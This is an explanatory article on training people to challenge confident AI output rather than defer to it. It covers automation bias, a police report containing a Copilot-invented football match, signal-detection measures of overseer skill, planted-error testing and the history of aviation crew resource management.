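# Training People to Challenge Confident AI Systems Instead of Deferring to Them

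## What it means to defer to an AI system or to challenge it

People in hospitals, police forces, schools and software companies check the work of AI systems to catch mistakes, but these checks often fail because people accept confident answers that are wrong. Psychologists began studying this problem in the 1990s, when the systems were cockpit computers. Aviation and medicine have worked even longer on a related problem, junior staff who keep quiet when a superior is wrong, so their training methods are an obvious place to look for a remedy. An *overseer* is a person with the authority and duty to check, question or stop an AI system's output or actions. A good overseer tells wrong output from right, since objecting to everything would stop every error but also make the system useless.

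A British police report from October 2025 is a clear example of the failure. West Midlands Police had advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which counsels the city council on safety at sports grounds, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that away fans should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to put its evidence in writing so that members could reconsider. The force's report of 24 October cited a match that never took place, stating that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

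The chief inspector of constabulary investigated the affair for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the most senior level of the force had apparently approved the report before it went out. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had used no AI in preparing it. Another interviewee told them that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error. But some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help write it.

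The invented match did not cause the ban, which came eight days earlier. The officers who approved the report may not have known that an AI system had supplied part of it, in which case they deferred to a colleague's document and only indirectly to Copilot. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that confidential evidence also traced some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in 2024, to a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated those claims to the safety group and to Parliament. The committee concluded that the force had "failed to do even basic due diligence".

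### Deference, challenge and reliance

*Deference* means accepting an AI system's answer or action because of its source, without judging it oneself. An officer who copies a search result about a match into a report because Copilot produced it is deferring. A *challenge* is an explicit doubt or objection that calls for evidence, a pause or a change before work continues. The officer could have challenged the result by asking which competition the match was in. An *override* is a stronger step, in which the overseer replaces the AI's decision or stops it. The overseer has to be right to override, but can raise a challenge while the question is still open.

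*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A course could therefore lower the trust people report in a questionnaire without changing what they accept at work. People may under-rely on a system because they overrate their own ability, or because they saw it fail once and dismissed it, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion.

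Deference and over-reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A reviewer who accepts a correct answer without checking it has deferred, but has caused no immediate harm. If the reviewer instead checks a wrong answer carefully and still finds it convincing, that is over-reliance without deference. In that case, the reviewer needed better evidence or more knowledge of the subject, and more willingness to question the answer would not have helped.

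Nobody has a good figure for how often overseers accept wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The yearly number of such cases rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents between 2015 and 2025. The definition included any reliance on AI without adequate checking, and the database holds only reported failures, so the count shows that the problem persists but not how often it occurs.

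### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss problems the automation does not flag, even when evidence of the mistake is available. Researchers call following the wrong advice an error of commission and missing the problem an error of omission. A radiologist commits an error of commission by reporting a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by missing a real tumour that the software did not mark.

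In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants work through a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The people without it did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted them. Lack of information cannot explain that result, since the right answer was on the display. Someone reading an AI-written report seldom has such instruments and has to look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

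*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Romeo and Conti find partial support for older accounts that attribute automation bias to excessive trust or overstretched attention, and they add other influences, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard an answer is to verify. Explanations from the AI are a weak remedy because they can make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple explanations can also strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti see the user's own effort as the most promising point of intervention, because people who put more work into verification were less complacent about bad recommendations.

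Romeo and Conti's review left out studies of trust that did not address automation bias, so it covers people accepting wrong answers more fully than people rejecting right ones. It also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on how people use AI.

Automation bias also interacts with confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti cite evidence that people rely too much on a model when it agrees with what they already believe, and too little when it might correct them. The police case may be an example. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the Maccabi fans had shaped the force's assessment, and wrote that its recommendation should have faced "greater challenge and consideration" inside the force. When a false claim suits the reader's view, both the machine's fluency and the reader's expectations make it easier to believe.

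### Trusting a better judge

It is often sensible for people to accept answers they could not have produced themselves. AI is the better judge on a growing number of tasks, and an overseer who ignored this would do harm. Trust in an AI is justified when a person has evidence of its reliability, such as a good record on similar questions, and has seen nothing to suggest that the present case is unusual. New evidence can overturn that judgement. A person who defers, by contrast, either has no evidence of the AI's reliability or has stopped looking at it.

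Suppose an AI system answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an overseer working alone answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23, with the AI right on 19 and the overseer right on 4. Overriding the AI at every disagreement would correct 4 wrong answers but change 19 right answers to wrong ones. If the overseer always deferred, the pair would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

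The overseer adds value by picking out the 4 of the 23 disagreements in which the AI is wrong, which is a reason to prefer challenging the AI to overriding it immediately. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that the AI is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for a source or look at the raw data. In practice, there are probably fewer than 4 errors for the overseer to catch, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

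### The overseer as superior and as junior

The overseer has formal authority over the AI system and can reject its output, while the system has no power to discipline anyone. Yet the overseer may behave like a trainee beside an eminent consultant. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models imitate experts, with citations, orderly structure, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. The models state invented facts as fluently as true ones, so the usual signs that a speaker is unsure are missing. Employers can add to the effect by treating the system as authoritative. Before the EU had an AI law, the European Parliament warned that people may place so much confidence in AI "that they trust it more than their own judgement" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

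This inversion makes the experience of older professions relevant, including crew resource management, the team training airlines developed to improve communication and assertiveness among crews. But the resemblance is only partial. A first officer who doubts a captain may be sure of the facts but afraid to say so, whereas an overseer has nothing to fear from an AI system. Overseers are more likely to be held back by doubt about their own knowledge and by the work of checking, and training in courage does little about either. They have to *speak up*, in the strict sense of voicing a concern to someone with more authority, when they take the objection to a manager who wants the work finished.

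### From noticing an error to stopping it

An overseer stops an error only if three things happen in turn. Somebody notices that the output may be wrong, that person decides to object, and somebody acts on the objection. The share of errors stopped is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the step before it succeeded:

P(stopped) = P(noticed) × P(objection, if noticed) × P(action, if objection)

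The figures below are invented. They compare two workplaces that use the same training course, which raises the chance of objecting from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Workplace | Noticing | Objecting | Acting on it | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors easy to see, before training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Errors easy to see, after training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Errors hard to see, before training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 16% |
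| Errors hard to see, after training | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 24% |

When people notice 90% of errors, the course leads them to stop another 24 in every 100. When they notice 30%, they stop only another 8, and even staff who voiced every doubt would stop only 27 in every 100. Doubling that 30% chance of noticing to 60%, while leaving willingness to object at 60%, would work better and stop 32 in every 100.

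The formula is a simplification. People who expect to have to object may look harder for errors, which would raise the first probability along with the second. Managers who hear many objections may start to ignore them, which would lower the third. The formula also leaves out objections to correct outputs, which will become more common if a course only makes people readier to object. Researchers therefore measure discrimination (how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones) separately from threshold (how much doubt a person needs before objecting).

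Noticing errors is likely to be the weak step when the AI is good. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews decades of research on people who monitor automation, much of it in simulated tasks. It describes what the researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum, which is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they need to. People also turn to other tasks when automation frees them to do so. The review adds that making a system more transparent helps only if someone is paying attention to it. Most of these findings predate today's language models, but people's attention can drift from any kind of machine that nearly always works.

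The final step can also fail, as it did at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025. The school used Omnilert software to scan camera footage for guns. According to a timeline from school officials in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the software sent an alert for review at 7:04 in the evening, and reviewers checked and cancelled it within about two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to a school police officer. The student in the picture had been holding a bag of Doritos. In an interview cited in a CNN story carried by KRDO, the student said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed a gun. The reviewers had recognized the error and promptly overridden it, but fifteen people had received the notification, and the cancellation did not stop one of them, the principal, from passing the alert on.

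### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names automation bias in its text, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to mention any cognitive bias explicitly. Its oversight rules concern "high-risk" systems: safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended law, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do the following:

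- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The list covers every step from noticing to action, but it sets no standard for how many wrong outputs an overseer should catch, and it deals more with override than with challenge. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,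 and must support them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

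Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. The same amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, a duty that EU legislators argued did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. Providers and deployers now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. They are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. An employer can therefore meet Article 4 without finding out whether its training has made anyone better at catching errors.

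Laux and Ruschemeier wrote before the amendment, but their criticisms still apply because it did not change the wording of Article 14. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. Providers may decide that a written warning is enough. Those who do more could lead overseers to discount good output, and some of the harm would fall on the people whose cases the system helps to decide. Enforcement is also difficult because one bad decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful overseer can also be wrong. Showing it takes a record of many decisions and an independent way to tell which answers were right, which may not exist for many of the decisions that people oversee.

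## How to measure whether people challenge well

An employer can't tell whether training has improved people's judgment just by counting how often they challenge AI outputs. If staff questioned 13 of every 100 outputs before a course and 43 after it, they may have become better at spotting errors, or only readier to object. To tell which, an evaluator has to know which outputs were wrong and score people separately on the right ones and the wrong ones.

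### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal, such as a tumour on a scan, from a noisy background. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check AI, because it measures discrimination and threshold separately.

The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Rejecting an output here means either challenging it or overriding it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and threshold, written c, are then:

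d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that every output raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer, who rejects any output that raises more doubt than a fixed threshold. The doubts about right outputs form one bell curve, and the doubts about wrong outputs form another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the middles of the two curves is d′, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The distance from the halfway point between the curves to the threshold is c. A reviewer with a positive c needs more doubt before objecting than one with a negative c.

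Take an invented case in which a reviewer sees 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, before and after one of two courses.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After course A | 7 | 36 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After course B | 7 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

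Only course B makes the reviewer better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. After course A, d′ is slightly lower, and the reviewer objects more often but is mistaken in five of every six objections. Both courses raise the hit rate by the same amount, so a test that scored only hits would rank them equal, and a count of challenges would put course A far ahead, with 43 against 16. Course B also lowers c, although the reviewer rejects no more right outputs than before, because the halfway point between the curves moves when they draw apart.

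These numbers must represent long-run rates. One reviewer's results on ten errors would be far too noisy, since the 95% interval around the first d′ of 1.03 runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.9. Small tests also produce hit rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend the usual correction of adding half a case to the count and one to the total, so a reviewer who catches all 10 errors scores 10.5 out of 11. They also advise estimating d′ over several tasks. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, so they have an interest in the subject, but these formulas are standard.

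The hit rate also combines noticing an error with deciding to object. An evaluator can separate the two by asking reviewers to rate privately how likely each output is to be wrong. If their ratings are accurate but they rarely object, the course should work on willingness to object. Hospital researchers use rating scales to separately score how clearly people voice an objection.

### When more suspicion is worth having

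Course A may still be worth the money. People who take it catch 3 more errors than people with no training, but they also make 27 more needless challenges, or nine for each extra error caught. The course is therefore worthwhile if missing one error does more harm than making nine needless challenges. That could easily be true where a missed error means a wrong drug dose and a needless challenge means a minute with a reference book. It is unlikely to be true of typing errors in internal memos.

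Even then, course A is a poor way to catch those three errors. A reviewer who kept the original d′ of 1.03 but objected more readily could reject 7 wrong outputs while rejecting about 28 right ones, compared with 36 after course A. Telling reviewers to object more readily might do as well for less money, if it didn't make them worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

According to Peh and colleagues' general rule for the best threshold, a reviewer should object when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear with a wrong output than with a right one. The required multiple is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, multiplied by how bad a needless challenge is relative to a missed error. With 90 right outputs, 10 wrong ones and a miss that is nine times as bad as a needless challenge, the multiple is 9 × 1/9 = 1, which corresponds to a c of exactly 0. If only 2% of outputs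 are wrong, a miss has to be 49 times as bad to justify the same threshold. So when errors are rare, a reviewer who seldom objects may be behaving sensibly.

The break-even figure also assumes that the cost of a needless challenge stays fixed, which will not hold if managers start to ignore objections.

### Reliance rates and switching

Most experiments on AI advice use other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight an under-reliance rate.

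| Measure | What it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted (1 − H) | The correct answers |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of right outputs rejected (F) | The correct answers |
| Agreement fraction | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Only the final answers |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | An initial human answer |
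| Weight of advice | How far a person moves an estimate towards the AI's | An initial answer on a numerical scale |
| Relative AI reliance | Of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share that end right | An initial human answer and the correct answers |
| Relative self-reliance | Of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share that end right | An initial human answer and the correct answers |
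| Appropriate-reliance score | Right outputs accepted plus wrong outputs rejected, as a share of all outputs | The correct answers |

Reporting both the over-reliance and under-reliance rates gives the same information as d′ and c. The agreement fraction is easy to collect, but it cannot distinguish someone who copied the AI from someone who reached the same answer alone. For that reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The switch fraction is also limited to these cases, but it ignores who was right, so a high value is good only if the AI is usually right when the two disagree.

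Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also account for which answers were correct. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Both measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as people did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Few workplaces operate that way, and people may be slower to give up an answer they have committed to. Relative self-reliance also leaves out every case in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong. When the AI is more accurate than the person, these cases may make up most of its errors, and an overseer has to look for evidence to catch them.

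*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In the terms used here, H is 0.80 and F is 0.66, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. (The paper counts accepting right advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.) People rejected the AI's answer often and not very selectively. The AI was right in more than half of the disagreements, so they would have done better to accept its answer more often.

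In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), 432 students predicted the output of 14 short Python programs with help from a chatbot that deliberately gave wrong advice on six of them. The students followed the wrong advice 86% of the time and rejected right advice only 2.4% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.90 and a c of about 1.5, which is a very high threshold for rejecting advice.

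The students' rates are not directly comparable with those from the ten datasets, so the difference between them is not good evidence that the students are more gullible. The students saw the chatbot's recommendation together with the problem, and the researchers counted every problem. Berger and colleagues' percentages cover only the cases where a person had formed a different view.

The same experiment shows the problem with a single appropriate-reliance score. The students averaged 62%, but a student who accepted all 14 recommendations without reading them would have scored 57%, because eight were right. In a workplace where 2% of outputs are wrong, accepting everything would score 98%.

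### Good bets that turn out badly

All these measures judge a decision by how it turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this can mislead. Someone who follows an AI with good reason to trust it has chosen sensibly even when the answer is wrong, but the usual definition counts that choice as over-reliance. The definition also produces contradictions. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, yet researchers who apply the definition often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice.

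Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and they divide the shortfall into two parts. The first is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. It equals what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the person did. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting or rejecting the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

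The earlier example, in which the AI is right on 95 questions in 100 and the overseer is right on 80, shows how the division works. They disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on 19 of those and the overseer on the other four. Assume the evidence would let an ideal overseer identify all four of these AI errors, for a score of 99. Suppose the real overseer rejects the AI's answer eight times, but the AI was wrong in only two of those cases. The pair then gets 91 right. An ideal overseer who also had to reject eight answers would catch all four errors, reject four right answers and score 95. Of the eight points lost, four come from rejecting too often and four from rejecting the wrong cases. Telling the overseer how accurate the AI is might recover the first four, but recovering the others requires better checking.

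The method needs the person's own answer in advance and a good estimate of what the ideal decision-maker could know, so it suits laboratories better than offices. It also assumes that people accept or reject each output whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's reply can be partly right, and that a user may adopt its argument but reject its recommendation, or influence the reply over several turns. They suggest measuring how much of the text remains in the final version and recording whether people open the sources. For a long report, an evaluator can also score each factual statement as a separate output, so that H and F can be used again.

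### Four levels of evidence about a course

Organisations often evaluate training by asking staff what they thought of it. Donald Kirkpatrick's widely used framework treats this as the lowest of four levels:

- *Reactions*: whether people liked the course and found it useful.
- *Learning*: whether they know or can do more at the end of it, for example by scoring a higher d′ on a test.
- *Behaviour*: whether they do their jobs differently, for example by catching more errors in ordinary work without rejecting more right outputs.
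- *Results*: whether the organisation gets what it wanted, such as fewer wrong outputs reaching customers or patients.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) applied the framework to 28 published accounts of the team training that began in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the evidence on learning and behaviour was mixed, and the reviewers could not determine whether the training had made anyone safer. Results are the most important level but also the hardest to measure, partly because accidents are rare and have many causes.

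People's confidence in their skill is weak evidence that they have it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that compared how much 50 students thought they had over-relied on a chatbot with how much they had. The correlation was 0.36, so the self-ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation. Students who over-relied more were also more satisfied with the chatbot. In the pilot, students who were confident in their programming relied on the AI more appropriately, but in the later experiment with 432 students, appropriate reliance had almost no correlation with programming confidence (0.02) or self-rated AI literacy (0.03).

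In the larger experiment, students who reported more trust in the chatbot tended to have worse appropriate-reliance scores (a correlation of −0.42). This is partly because the chatbot was wrong on 43% of the problems. If it had nearly always been right, trusting students might have scored best. The researchers also measured trust after the task, so they cannot say whether the trust or the reliance came first.

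A course that makes people feel more able to question AI has produced a result at the level of reactions, but an evaluator still has to find out whether they catch more errors. People who supervise AI agents can also feel in control when they are not.

### How many errors a study needs

Measuring behaviour at work runs into a shortage of errors. Suppose a course raises the hit rate from 40% to 60%, a large improvement. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong outputs it needs in each group, trained and untrained, is:

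n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the z values for the significance level and the power. If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding 94 errors per group takes about 4,700 outputs per group, and somebody has to establish the correct answer for each output.

The required sample is larger than this because the formula assumes that every judgement is independent. A careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few, so twenty judgements from one person contain less information than twenty from different people. The standard adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's judgements. With 20 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement nearly triples to 273 errors, or about 13,600 outputs per group. With 5 errors each, the requirement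 is only 132 errors, but the study then needs 27 reviewers in each group instead of 14. Adding reviewers usually helps more than giving the same reviewers more work.

The evaluator should assign people to the course at random, since volunteers may already be more careful. If whole teams take the course together, the evaluator should both randomize and adjust the results by team. The untrained group has to take the same tests at the same times, because people also improve with experience.

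### Planted errors and the airport example

The main argument for planting errors is that few organisations can check 13,600 outputs by hand. The evaluator knows where the planted errors are, can choose how many to use and can give everybody the same ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues that planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

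Airports have used the idea on a large scale. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags while security officers are screening them, and many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch less than a minimum share of the planted threats must take remedial training and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of them.

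That figure is only a hit rate, so an officer could raise it by stopping more bags. Long queues may discourage this at an airport, but a reviewer of AI text might not face that pressure. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, and giving full credit only to people who correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the projected images. After correction for how the images were sampled, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had added the threat to a bag. Officers recognise some of the planted images, so the 88% may overstate how many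 real weapons they would find, and they might start looking for the flaws instead of the weapons.

Planting errors in AI text presents similar problems. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about a document, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now let the model write an honest draft and use a program to insert the error afterwards. The inserted sentence still has to match the surrounding style, and real past mistakes are probably the best source of errors. An evaluator can check whether the planted errors are recognizable by telling reviewers at the end that some errors were planted and asking them to guess which. If reviewers can tell planted errors from natural ones, the share of planted errors they catch is a poor guide to how many natural ones they would catch.

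Reviewers may also use a second AI system to check for errors. Peh and colleagues found that a current model, given a flawed draft and its source, corrected every error in all 15 runs. That may satisfy an employer who only wants errors caught, but an evaluator measuring whether a course improved people's judgement has to control which tools they use or plant errors that the tools miss.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

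Planting errors also makes them more common, which changes how people look for them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

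People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find this shift, with little loss in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. False alarms therefore usually fall as misses rise. Feedback, which repeatedly shows people that there was nothing to find, also matters. In a blood-cell identification task, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback on their answers, but not when they received none.

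*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) showed in a field experiment that an employer can move the threshold without changing the work. On a commercial platform, 290 people labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. One in three images was a test item with a known answer, and people received feedback after judging it. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images for everyone, but 20% of the test items for some people and 50% for others. Those who saw more cancerous test items missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

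Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed cases. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised that share further, because voting strengthens whatever most people already do.

Planting enough errors to make 10% of outputs wrong would cut the study from 4,700 outputs per group to 940, before the adjustment for correlated judgements. But errors would then be five times as common as usual and, given the results above, reviewers would probably catch more of them than they normally do. The comparison between trained and untrained groups stays fair if both see the same mixture, but neither group's hit rate would show what share of errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. To measure that, an employer has to plant few errors, over a long period and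 among many reviewers.

It is also uncertain how far the effect applies to reading. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of people searching pictures, and not all of those studies find the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Checking an argument or a calculation takes longer than looking at an image, and rarity may affect it differently.

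### Ethics, retention and unfamiliar errors

Testing people with planted errors means deceiving them at work. Airports can do this safely because the software changes only the screening image and immediately notifies officers who spot a planted threat that it was fictitious. A false dose planted in a draft message could harm a patient if the reviewer missed it, so the system must remove every planted error before the output leaves review. Staff should know in advance that their employer plants errors and how it will use the scores, but not where the errors are.

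Employers should be cautious about penalising individuals for low scores. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 60% will, by chance alone, catch fewer than half of 20 planted errors about one time in eight. If people can lose shifts over a bad score, they also have a strong reason to learn what planted errors look like and tell others.

A test on the last day of a course is weak evidence of how well people will challenge the AI months later. The evaluator should repeat the test after several months, measuring both H and F again and using fresh errors because people may remember the old ones. If d′ has not fallen but c has returned to its old level, people can still recognise errors but have become reluctant to object, and a reminder may be enough. If d′ has fallen, they probably need more practice.

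The test also has to include kinds of error that the course did not cover. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls, but only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that students were looking harder for the features of the letter they had seen most.

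Spotting letters is far simpler than checking an AI's work, but the same thing could easily happen with planted errors. Reviewers who repeatedly see invented citations in training may become very good at finding them, and their hit rate will look excellent on a test made up of invented citations. An evaluator can guard against this by leaving some kinds of error out of the course, such as wrong units or missing warnings, and reporting results for those separately.

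## Speaking up in the cockpit and crew resource management

Around 1981, airlines began training junior crew to question captains, so aviation probably has more experience than any other industry in teaching people to challenge someone they would normally defer to. The training was a response to a series of accidents in the 1970s, two of which almost every course still uses.

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of KLM 4805 had started the take-off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) quotes the KLM flight engineer as asking, "Is he not clear then?" The captain asked what the engineer had said, and the engineer repeated the question. The captain answered that the other aircraft was clear and continued the take-off.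 The engineer had noticed the danger but raised it as a question, which the captain could settle with a confident answer.

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem, until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The crash is one of 37 accidents in the National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). The list of errors at the back of the study omits names, but one sequence fits this flight. In that sequence, the captain set no time limit for starting the approach, assigned nobody to monitor the fuel, and accepted a turn away from the airport. The first officer and the flight engineer did not raise concerns about the fuel in time, and neither challenged the decision to keep circling.

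After the Portland crash, the NTSB called for airlines to teach captains a more participative management style and the rest of the crew to be assertive. In June 1979, NASA held a workshop with the airline industry in San Francisco called *Resource Management on the Flight Deck*. The resources included the other people in the cockpit, whose knowledge the captains in these accidents had failed to use. Airlines called the resulting courses cockpit resource management, and later renamed them crew resource management (CRM) as they added flight attendants and dispatchers.

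### What a course contains

In 1993 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that, as the NTSB summarises it, divided CRM into three parts. Crews first learn the ideas through lectures, group exercises and videos. Full crews then fly realistic scenarios in a simulator and review video of their own performance. After that, instructors and managers have to keep reinforcing the ideas in everyday flying. The guidance included this third part because research by NASA and the FAA had found that, without recurrent training, attitudes tended to return to where they had started.

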